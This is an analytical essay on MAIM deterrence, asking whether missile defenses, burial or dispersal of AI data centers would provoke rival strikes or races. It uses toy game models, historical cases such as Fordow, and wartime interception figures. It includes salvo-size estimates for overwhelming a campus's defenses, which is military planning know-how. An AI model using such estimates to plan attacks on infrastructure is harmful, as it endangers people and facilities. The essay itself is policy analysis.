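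The ABM debate therefore supports the advice against hardening less than the MAIM paper suggests. Opponents of missile defense feared that interceptors shielding a whole country would stop retaliation, and Lawfare's podcast interview with Hendrycks includes the same warning. A few interceptors around a data center in Texas would leave American cities as exposed to Chinese missiles as before. China's worry would be that they protect a project that might one day design a national shield, so the ABM argument applies to them only indirectly. Hendrycks and Khoja list advanced missile defense among the "superweapons" that a superintelligence might produce.

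Hendrycks and Khoja may still be right about hardening. If a data center is like a weapons plant, fortifying it could be more provocative than defending a city, because it takes away the rival's chance to act. But then the way governments reacted when a rival buried its nuclear facilities, as Iran did, is a better guide than the history of the ABM Treaty.

The Iranian comparison also has a large gap, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, the United States and China, both nuclear-armed, would threaten each other. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet have responded with a nuclear weapon.

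Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* touches on the same difference in a footnote. For the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, owning the weapons is acceptable and launching them is the red line, while for every other country the red line is building them. MAIM would extend this stricter rule to the great powers, and to a technology that private companies develop openly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to follow strategic realities, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

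### The conditions that defenses affect

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them. Defenses at data centers bear on these three:

- **Visibility.** A country can see nuclear missiles coming in time to react. It may not see an AI project that its rival has put underground or spread over many sites, and even a visible project doesn't reveal how capable the AI is.
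- **Survival of the means to respond.** Nuclear forces can ride out a first strike and still retaliate. Nobody knows whether a state could still respond after an attack by advanced AI.
- **Success of the response.** An enemy cannot intercept a full nuclear retaliation. A maiming attack might fail, or the victim might rebuild or move the training elsewhere, and hardened sites would make failure more likely.

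AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the problem with the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters in the following days and weeks, yet some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Superintelligence would probably leave no such physical trace.

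Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to meet these standards, which are those of retaliatory deterrence. They add that mutual assured destruction has itself survived some strain on its assumptions. MAIM also has the more modest aim of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

The reply deals well enough with the condition about surviving a first strike, since a saboteur who acts early has no first strike to survive, but it does not help with the other two conditions. Preemption depends more on visibility than retaliation does, and a training run may be harder to detect than a missile launch. Preemption also needs a higher rate of success. McNamara estimated that the United States could lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still deter the Soviet Union, whereas a maiming attack that destroys a fifth of a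 rival's chips probably delays the project by only some weeks. Partial defenses could therefore matter a good deal against sabotage, even though they would hardly matter against a nuclear arsenal.

The limited time horizon helps Hendrycks and Khoja's argument more. If MAIM only has to last a few years, a bunker that takes ten years to dig will not directly weaken it, though the digging may still frighten a rival.

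### Four data centers compared

The label "data center" covers buildings that do very different work, and the right comparison changes with the work.

A campus that only trains a frontier model is the closest to an enrichment plant. The rival wants to prevent the model from being completed, and visible defenses during a major training run would suggest that the owner means to finish it. The likeness is strongest before training ends. The owner can copy a finished model to other sites, much as a country can truck enriched uranium away from the plant, so a later strike would destroy the campus but not the model. It might still slow the owner down, because running thousands of copies of the model also takes many chips.

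A cluster that serves hospitals and banks is more like a city, because disabling it would hurt patients and depositors but do little to slow a superintelligence project. Protecting it would do almost no harm in practice, even though a strict reading of the hostage argument implies that its owner should leave it exposed. China's deterrent rests on its ability to destroy American cities, which guarding a cluster doesn't change. The hostage argument would become a serious objection only if the United States tried to shield most of its civilian infrastructure.

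Suppose instead that a cluster runs a military's air defense, matching radar tracks and assigning interceptors. The cluster resembles a silo if those interceptors guard airfields, missile bases and command posts, because keeping it running helps a retaliatory force survive. If the interceptors form a thick defense of the whole country, the cluster is part of the kind of shield that the ABM Treaty banned. The Modern War Institute asks how far AI-enabled missile defense will become entangled with nuclear deterrence, and describes American plans on this as vague.

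A maiming attack on such a cluster could also easily be mistaken for the start of a war, because air forces commonly begin a campaign by disabling the enemy's air defenses. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review's examples included attacks on warning systems. The Modern War Institute warns that tampering with a highly capable AI in this role might disable the safeguards that keep it under control. It suggests that nuclear powers might come to treat some kinds of interference as off limits.

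Horowitz (2026) gives another reason to want such military systems to survive. He argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capabilities are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A government that expects to lose its air defense network in the first minutes of a war would presumably feel more pressure to automate its response.

### Why a mixed site is hard to read

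Suppose that one site does all this work and can switch between the tasks within hours. Few real sites would be so flexible, because hospital records and bank ledgers run mostly on ordinary processors and a military network needs its own security. But the AI chips could plausibly switch jobs, since the same hardware can train a frontier model, read medical scans or process radar data.

A rival that sees interceptors going up around such a site has to guess why they are there. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Say the rival starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the owner plans a bid for superintelligence, and believes that an owner with such a plan would defend the site nine times out of ten. An innocent owner would defend a pure training campus only one time in ten, but would defend a site that runs air defense eight times in ten. For the campus, Bayes' rule gives

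(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

| Rival's suspicion of a bid | Training campus | Mixed site |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 20% | 20% |
| After seeing defenses | 69% | 22% |
| After seeing none | 3% | 11% |

Defenses more than triple the rival's suspicion at the campus but barely change it at the mixed site, where an innocent owner would have built them too. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's inference that a government reveals belligerent intentions by hardening its projects, at least where the government has another good reason to harden them. The rival still faces about a one-in-five chance of a superintelligence project at the mixed site, though, and the interceptors make such a project harder to stop, whatever they were built for. Leaving the mixed site undefended would also do less to reassure the rival.

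Inspecting a data center to learn what it is running would help, but that knowledge goes out of date within hours. Even an accurate description of the work may not show whether it threatens a rival. MIRI observes that frontier AI improves in broad ways, so a model that a developer trains to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. However, a rival that noticed a switch to AI research would still have time to respond if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence.

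The owner may not have decided how it will eventually use the chips either. A government might fortify a data center in good faith to protect its air defense, and a later government could use the same protected chips in an AI race. Military planners who follow McNamara's rule of preparing for the worst plausible case will assume this from the start.

For those who favor MAIM, Delaney recommends remote data centers, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, where sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. He warns that an attack could look more escalatory than the attacker intended because AI is closely tied to economic and military power. Separate sites would also let a rival tell whether interceptors protect an air defense cluster or a training campus. But separate sites cost more, since idle chips in one building cannot easily take over work from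 another. An owner who expects sabotage may also prefer to keep hospital systems on the same site because their presence makes a rival hesitate to attack.

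## How defenses change the decisions to race and to strike

A rival that sees interceptors going up around a data center has to decide whether to attack. The owner, knowing this, has to decide whether to pursue superintelligence at all. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how defenses affect both decisions.

### When a race leads to war

Let s be the chance that a maiming attack disables the project. If the project survives, its owner gains G. If the attack succeeds, the owner loses L, mostly in wrecked buildings and chips. Racing also costs c either way. An owner who expects an attack will still race if

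(1 − s)G − sL > c.

Disabling the project is worth B to the rival. Attacking costs it K, mainly through the risk of a wider war, and it pays this cost whether or not the attack works. It therefore strikes if

sB > K.

If G = 10, L = 5, c = 1, B = 10 and K = 4, the owner races when s is below 0.6, and the rival strikes a project under way when s is above 0.4. When s is above 0.6, the rival's threat is believable and the owner would probably lose the project, so the owner stays out, which is the restraint that MAIM describes. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the project is likely enough to survive that the owner races, and the attack is likely enough to succeed that the rival strikes, so there is a war. Below 0.4, the attack would fail too often to be worth the risk, so the owner races unopposed.

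Now suppose that s starts at 0.9 and that defenses stop some share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Share of attacks stopped | s | Outcome if K = 4 | Outcome if K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | No race | No race |
| 20% | 0.72 | No race | No race |
| 40% | 0.54 | Race and attack | Unopposed race |
| 50% | 0.45 | Race and attack | Unopposed race |
| 60% | 0.36 | Unopposed race | Unopposed race |

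With K at 4, defenses lead to war if they stop between a third and about 56 percent of attacks. Weaker defenses change nothing, and stronger ones prevent the war because the rival gives up on attacking. Middling defenses are therefore the most dangerous, and an owner who wants a very strong defense will usually have a middling one first. These figures are not estimates of how many attacks real interceptors and bunkers would stop.

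The owner still has a reason to build. At s = 0.5, racing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 if the rival attacks and 9 if it doesn't, compared with zero for staying out. Compared with nobody racing, the rival loses 10 if it leaves the race unopposed and 9 if it strikes at s = 0.5.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race, because hardening would use up resources the state could have spent on research. The model partly supports them, but high costs rule out partial defenses more easily than defenses strong enough to deter an attack. If defenses cut s to 0.45, the owner is still attacked and its gross return from racing is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5 = 3.25, so racing is not worthwhile if the defenses cost more than 2.25. If they cut s to 0.36, the owner faces no attack and could pay up to 9 for them.

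### What an attack costs the attacker

If K is 7 instead of 4, the rival strikes only when s is above 0.7, and the band in which war occurs disappears. Once defenses stop more than about 22 percent of attacks, the rival no longer finds an attack worthwhile and the owner races unopposed. Deterrence fails sooner than it did with K at 4, but without a war. In general, the war band exists only if

K/B < (G − c)/(G + L).

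People who warn that hardening causes war and people who warn that it frees a state to race may therefore just have different values of K in mind.

The public evidence on K is thin. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, openly discussed attacks on a Chinese project. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, who thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option.

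The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied within days with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* It calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and notes that both countries have nuclear weapons. The editorial reveals little about what China would do, because a government that wants to avoid an attack has reason to make K sound high. But Stokes and the newspaper agree that bombing a data center carries a serious risk of war between nuclear powers.

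An attacker has little to lose from some attacks, however. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses how to avert attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He points out that deterrence by denial works only if attackers have something substantial to lose. Otherwise they have little reason not to try, even with a tiny chance of success. If K is 0.5, the rival in the model strikes whenever s is above 0.05, and defenses have to stop more than 94 percent of attacks before it gives up. With K this low, what follows is better described as constant covert sabotage, as in the tabletop exercises that MIRI reports, than as "war."

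K can also change while the data centers stay the same. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into a war. Once fighting began, defenses that a rival tolerated in peacetime, when K was 7, could put the two countries in the war band.

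Delaney advises people who would rather America race than accept MAIM to harden data centers and have the United States commit itself to severe retaliation. In the model, they appear to need both, because hardening alone could lead to war if K is low, while a believable threat of retaliation raises K and may close the war band first. The rival could also try to close the band by threatening assets unrelated to AI. If this raised L from 5 to 12.5 while K stayed at 4, the owner would race only when s was below 0.4, and the band would close. But attacks on such assets would probably raise K as well.

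### How leaders value the prize

G and B depend on what leaders think superintelligence would give them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a RAND war game that touches on this. Participants advised an American president following intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

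The participants disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected one recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those most concerned about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Six runs with American participants can't show how Chinese leaders would behave, but they suggest that the same facts can lead to very different values of B within one government.

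In his chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection, Fearon argues that a disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and could not be tested realistically, so even AGI could not give its owner much confidence in one. This implies a low B for any state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. If B is 5 rather than 10 and K is 4, the rival strikes only when s is above 0.8, and the war band disappears. Mueller raises the possibility that China has no interest in attacking because it expects to copy American advances and make better use of them.

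A very large G has the opposite effect. Once G exceeds 55, even a 90 percent chance of losing the project doesn't deter the owner from racing. Deterrence then fails even without defenses, and a rival with K at 4 strikes. Strong defenses could prevent that war. If leaders will treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival, there is less reason to worry that defenses will undermine deterrence, because there would be little deterrence to undermine.

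Mazarr also doubts that there is much deterrence to lose, for a different reason. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, s may already be too low for a conventional attack to be worthwhile. His argument conflicts with the claim that a few large sites matter most, and would be much weaker if destroying ten campuses were enough.

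### Striking before the defenses are finished

So far the defenses have been in place from the start, and the rival has known that the project was dangerous. In practice construction takes time, and the rival has to guess. Suppose the project is dangerous with a probability of 0.5, and waiting will reveal whether it is. A rival that strikes immediately may destroy a harmless data center, which gains it nothing. With s at 0.9 and K at 4, the strike is worth

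0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 0.5.

A rival that waits attacks only if the project turns out to be dangerous, so it runs the risk of escalation only half the time. If s stays at 0.9, waiting is worth

0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 4) = 2.5,

and the rival waits. But if the owner is building defenses that will cut s to 0.45, waiting is worth only

0.5 × (0.45 × 10 − 4) = 0.25,

and the rival does better to strike now. The break-even point is s = 0.5, so a planned defense can prompt an early strike if the rival expects it to stop more than about 44 percent of attacks. Since only this expectation matters, the MAIM paper's warning about rumors holds in the model.

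The result depends heavily on the numbers. If K is 7, an immediate strike is worth −2.5, so the rival always prefers to wait. If K is 4 but the chance that the project is dangerous is only 40 percent, striking now is worth −0.4. The rival will strike early only if it is already quite suspicious and thinks it can attack without disastrous escalation.

Building defenses can itself increase suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that hardening reveals belligerent intentions. In the earlier example of a pure training campus, seeing defenses raised the rival's suspicion from 20 to 69 percent. The table keeps K at 4 and shows how that change combines with a closing window.

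| Rival's suspicion | Strike now | Wait, s stays at 0.9 | Wait, s falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 69% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

A rival that is 69 percent sure still prefers to wait if it can attack just as well later. A rival that is only 20 percent sure also waits, even if attacking will soon be harder, because an immediate attack would probably hit an innocent project. The rival strikes early only if it is suspicious enough and running out of time, and fortifying a training campus can both raise its suspicion and shorten the time it has left. At a site that also runs air defense, the same construction raised suspicion to only 22 percent, so the rival would wait.

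Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a state that also refuses transparency and negotiation, even after others have taken milder steps against it. That refusal is stronger evidence of the state's intentions than hardening its data centers. But it falls short of the "ample confirmation" they call it, because innocent states also have reasons to refuse inspections. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart that monitoring would expose a state's military and economic secrets.

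An owner who foresees an early strike may decide not to build, or may build in secret. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyze this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a formal study of preventive war. If a rival can see an arms program and would find a preventive war worthwhile, the threat of war alone can stop the program. War is more likely when the rival is unsure what the other side is doing. By this reasoning, a defense that an owner can start in secret is more dangerous than one that rivals can see from the start.

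### Iran and the "zone of immunity"

Iran began building the Fordow enrichment plant in secret, inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, and President Barack Obama said its size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful program. By early 2012 Iran was enriching uranium there. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", with so much of its program under rock that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it.

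Barak was describing the fall in s that prompts an early strike in the model, and his allies took him seriously. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported in February 2012 that the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, saw a strong likelihood of an Israeli attack that spring, but Israel did not attack then. In recordings broadcast on Israeli television in 2015, Barak said that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to attack between 2010 and 2012 but ran into obstacles, including opposition from the military chief and senior ministers.

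Israel also had less to lose by waiting than Barak's phrase suggests. The United States had heavier bombs that might reach Fordow, so the plant could still be vulnerable even if Israel could not destroy it. The 2015 nuclear agreement then stopped enrichment there for some years.

Russia's sale of S-300 air defense missiles to Iran is a second test. They signed the contract in 2007, and Israel lobbied against it for years, partly because the missiles would make an air attack harder. Russia suspended the sale in 2010 and lifted the suspension in 2015. Iran received the missiles in 2016 and placed some at Fordow. Israel had nine years' notice and didn't attack before the missiles arrived. Diplomacy helped delay the delivery, and the delay probably made it easier for Israel to wait.

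Israel did attack in June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later, dropping twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow. Before the attack, Israeli strikes had destroyed much of Iran's S-300 force, and a war in Lebanon had badly weakened Hezbollah, the armed group Iran had relied on to retaliate. In the model's terms, s had risen and K had fallen. Iran could have repaired its air defenses eventually, so Israel had some reason to act while they were down. But the attack came about 16 years after Fordow was exposed, and Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium was at least as important a reason.

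The campaign that the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026 fits the timing argument better. Satellite images had shown Iran working on a deeper site near Natanz, another center of its enrichment program. After the attack began, Netanyahu said that Iran had been building underground bunkers that would have made its missile and nuclear programs immune within months. Barak had made the same argument, but Netanyahu's government had acted on it. But Netanyahu was justifying a war already under way, and the attackers had other aims, including destroying Iran's missile forces and changing the government in Tehran.

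Iran's experience supports a modest version of the timing claim. Unfinished defenses can lead a government to consider an early strike and help it justify one, but other circumstances seem to decide whether it attacks. China would lack one advantage that helped Israel wait, because it could not count on a stronger ally to attack American data centers that became too well protected for Chinese forces. On the other hand, K would be much higher for an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

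### Defenses that rivals allowed

Many governments have completed major defenses without being attacked. The United States responded to the Soviet missile defenses around Moscow by building more weapons rather than attacking the defenses. When the United States placed THAAD missile defense launchers in South Korea in 2017, China objected that the system's radar could be used to monitor Chinese territory. It punished South Korean businesses and discouraged tourism to South Korea but used no force. In both cases K was enormous, because an attack would have meant war with a nuclear power or its ally.

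Israel's reactor at Dimona is closer to the case of a suspected superintelligence project. Israel protected it with American Hawk missiles in the 1960s. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt threatened preventive war in 1966 if Israel built nuclear weapons, and Egyptian aircraft flew over the site in May 1967, but Egypt never bombed the reactor. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear program, argues that the flights added to the fears that led Israel to strike first that June. The danger here was that the state with the protected plant would attack, which the model doesn't allow for.

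During the War of Attrition in 1969 and 1970, Israeli aircraft repeatedly bombed surface-to-air missile sites that Egypt was building near the Suez Canal. The two countries were already fighting, so another raid added little to the risk of escalation. A ceasefire in August 1970 raised K, since a new raid could restart the fighting. Egypt then moved its missiles forward in violation of the terms, and Israel protested but did not resume bombing, even though its window to strike was still closing. In October 1973 the same missile belt protected the Egyptian army as it crossed the canal.

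Individual cases like these are easy to pick to suit an argument. A more systematic study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities if the two had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the other government was highly autocratic. These conditions mostly concern how threatening the program looks, so they correspond to B more than to s. They also exist to some degree between China and the United States, which fought each other in Korea.

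### How the model compares with other formal work

In the illustration, the rival strikes whenever it gains by doing so, and the two sides never bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would usually leave both better off. One reason he gave is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. In the timing example, the rival gains only 0.25 by striking now rather than waiting, while the owner stands to lose the whole site. The owner could avoid the attack by halting construction while s was still above 0.6, but only if the rival believed that work wouldn't resume after the crisis.

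Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. A slower shift leaves time for concessions along the way. A bunker that takes a decade to dig would therefore be less provocative than interceptor batteries that could arrive within weeks, if both eventually stopped the same share of attacks.

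Fearon's other main explanation is that states hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. The illustration also leaves this out, because it assumes both sides know s. In reality, nobody would have tested the defenses against a serious attack. Suppose K is 7, and the owner believes its defenses have cut s to 0.5, while the rival thinks they are nearly useless and puts s at 0.8. The owner races and the rival strikes, although there would be no war if they agreed on s, whatever its value. The owner could prevent this by showing that its defenses work, but only by revealing details that would help an attacker.

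In Powell's work on missile defense, states decide how much risk of disaster to run rather than making a single choice between attacking and doing nothing. Interceptors that leave a state's cities exposed don't let it run more risk, so his theory gives less reason to worry about protecting data centers than about protecting populations.

Deterrence might survive even if sabotage became impossible. Fearon compares serious conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Sabotage resembles the wrestling match, because the outcome depends on whether the attack can disable the project. A rival that could no longer reach the data centers might still threaten to let a crisis escalate out of control, as in the auction, and the side that cared more would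 have the advantage. This would be a much more dangerous way to stop a superintelligence project than cutting its power supply.

Formal studies of the AI race have mostly asked other questions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines why a developer would hurry to deploy AGI before a competitor, and contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. For the nuclear case, it calculates how large the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

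V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 102 for a strike to be worthwhile when π is 0.5, and 910 when π is 0.1. The condition for racing in the illustration has the same form, with 1 − s in place of π, L in place of D and c in place of I.

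In the study's AGI race, by contrast, players have no second strike to fear and cannot reduce the chance of global catastrophe by waiting, so the prize needed to justify deployment doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. The threat of a maiming attack would add a penalty that does affect racers' choices, and perfect defenses would remove that penalty. It would be much smaller than the catastrophe, though, since L is only what the owner loses in an attack.

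Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closest to modeling sabotage directly. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the result is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds growing risks that both sides share, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. If the prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point, vulnerability leads to sabotage rather than restraint, as it did in MIRI's exercises.

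*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and calculates how severe the dangers must be for a pause to serve their interests. The leader can pause from a position of strength, whereas the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In MAIM the laggard can also attack, but the leader's defenses make attacking less attractive. A laggard facing a well-protected leader might therefore take more risks with its own project instead of striking.

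The leader might also be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars that a state starts to secure the advantages of AGI for itself, as well as wars to deny them to a rival. Mueller also mentions a state that already has AGI and wants to preserve its lead. The illustration can't represent these cases because only one side has a project. If both sides had one, defenses around the laggard's data centers could keep it in the race and make the leader's attack less likely to succeed. The effect on stability would then depend partly on which side built the defenses.

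## What interceptors, burial and dispersal can protect

The model in the last section used invented values of s, the chance that a maiming attack disables a project. The real value depends on which weapons the attacker uses, how many the defender stops, and what the rest hit. The wars of 2025 and 2026 provide much evidence about interceptors. There is less evidence about burying data centers or spreading them out, but those measures may shorten the delay an attack causes more than interceptors do.

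### What air defenses have stopped

Interception rates vary widely with the type of weapon. Cheap attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly at about the speed of a light aircraft, and defenders can bring them down with guns, jammers, fighter aircraft or small interceptor drones. By the United Arab Emirates' own count, its forces intercepted 1,001 of the 1,072 Iranian drones they detected, or 93 percent, in the first six days of the war that began in February 2026 (Rasheed, *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones*).

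Ukraine does about as well against slow drones, but less well against a newer jet-powered version of the Shahed. Its general staff claimed to have shot down 89 percent of the ordinary type and 66 percent of the jets in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that in the last full week of November the rates were 91 percent for the slower drones, including decoys, and 77 percent for the jets, which by then made up nearly 60 percent of Russia's launches. Ukrainian crews who fly interceptor drones have complained that some of the new Shaheds are too fast to catch. This cycle of action and reaction seems to have taken months, rather than the years taken by the one McNamara described.

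Cruise missiles are small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar. A radar on a 20-meter mast can detect a missile at an altitude of 50 meters only when it is a little under 50 kilometers away, which leaves about three minutes to respond. The Emirates claimed to have intercepted all eight cruise missiles they detected, but eight is too few to reliably estimate the true interception rate.

Ballistic missiles arc high above the ground and come down at several kilometers a second. Few systems can stop them. The main ones are the American Patriot and longer-range THAAD, and Israel's Arrow. Israeli officials put their success rate against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025 at 86 percent. The United Arab Emirates reported that it destroyed 181 of 196 ballistic missiles, while 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. That is 92 percent, or 99 percent if the 13 were going to miss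 anyway. Qatar reported a day into the war that it had stopped 63 of 65 missiles, according to Middle East Eye.

Ukraine intercepts a far smaller share of ballistic missiles than of drones. The Zambian Observer's *Ukraine Intercepts Most Drones, but Ballistic Missiles Remain a Major Challenge* cites Ukrainian military figures for one large attack, in which defenders stopped 476 of 496 drones but only 4 of 24 Iskander-M ballistic missiles. A minor outlet's report on one night is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the severe shortage of Patriot interceptors that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described to the BBC, as reported in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026).

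A hypersonic glider starts on a rocket like a ballistic missile, then separates and maneuvers through the upper atmosphere. Ballistic warheads are just as fast, but the glider is harder to stop because the defender can't predict where it will be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. There is no interception rate for gliders from either war that could test this. The Ukrainian air force claims to have destroyed one Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile, but doesn't say how many Russia fired (UNN, *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October*, 2026).

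| Weapon | Gulf states, early 2026 | Ukraine, second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drones | 93% (UAE) | 89–91% |
| Jet-powered drones | No figure | 66–77% |
| Cruise missiles | 8 of 8 (UAE) | No rate |
| Ballistic missiles | 92% (UAE) | 4 of 24 in one attack |
| Hypersonic gliders | No figure | No figure |

All these figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to overstate how well their defenses work. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the United States has not independently verified the Gulf figures, but finds them consistent with Ukraine's interception rates when it has enough interceptors. The Gulf also had unusual help. According to *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington institute focused on American and Israeli security, the United States had moved extra Patriot and THAAD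 batteries and 200 fighter aircraft into the region before the war, and its strikes reduced Iran's ability to launch attacks. The report puts overall interception above 90 percent but warns that Iran made early progress with a plan to dismantle the defenses. Even at that rate, enough drones got through to damage Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain.

### How many missiles it takes

If a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile, about the rate the Emirates claim, it will usually let at least one through in an attack of ten or more. The chance that it stops all of ten missiles is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. For twenty, it is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent.

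One hit may not be enough to disable a large campus, though. The last column of this table assumes that it takes three.

| Missiles fired | All stopped | Average number of hits | Three or more hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 12% | 2 | 32% |
| 40 | 1% | 4 | 78% |

If a defense intercepts 90 percent of missiles, an attacker who wants to be 90 percent sure of at least three hits has to fire 52. Without the defense, three missiles would be enough if none missed. If the interception rate drops to 80 percent, a salvo of 20 has a 79 percent chance of landing at least three hits, about the same as a salvo of 40 would have at the 90 percent rate.

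The last column gives values of s, which can be used in the earlier model. That model produced war when s was between 0.4 and 0.6 and K, the rival's cost of attacking, was 4. For this campus, s lies in that range if the rival can send 23 to 30 missiles. With the same interceptors in place, a rival with fewer missiles has to let the owner race unopposed, while one with more still deters the race. The interceptors may also raise K by forcing the rival to fire more missiles, because a government can hope to pass off three missiles as a limited act but hardly 52.

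The calculation treats each interception as independent of the others. In practice, a single failure can disable the whole defense, as when an attack destroys the radar or the launchers run out of interceptors. Results in war will therefore tend to be better or worse than the table's figures, and less often close to them.

### Costs and stocks

An attack is cheap if drones are enough. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, puts the cost of an Iranian attack drone at roughly $25,000 to $40,000. Interceptor prices are less certain. *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks*, an analysis of the Emirati defenses reposted on Seenthis, cites the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance for a price of $3 million to $5 million for the newest Patriot missile. It puts the average cost of stopping a drone at $500,000 to $1.5 million. At those prices, 52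 drones would cost about $1.3 million to $2.1 million, and shooting at all of them would cost $26 million to $78 million.

Such a defense badly fails Nitze's test, which requires that adding defense cost less than adding the offense to overcome it. But the owner of a data center can weigh the cost of defense against the value of the site. The first phase of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a one-gigawatt cluster, costs $30 billion. The owner could spend $78 million to save it from an attack, and do so many times, before the total approached the value of the site. An unfavorable cost ratio wears down a government in a long war or an arms race, but it is a much weaker reason to leave a single valuable building undefended.

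The supply of interceptors limits missile defense more than money does. *Race to the Bottom*, Missile Matters' analysis of the missile war in the Gulf, assumes that defenders fire an average of 2.5 interceptors at each ballistic missile. At that rate, the 165 missiles that the Emirates detected in the first two days would have used up about 410. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the American stock of Patriot interceptors at about 2,000 before the fighting, with only 172 more due that fiscal year. The United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, it added, and had reportedly used more than 150 in June 2025. By the summer of 2026, the country had fewer than 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, which says there is no good alternative to the two systems against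 ballistic missiles.

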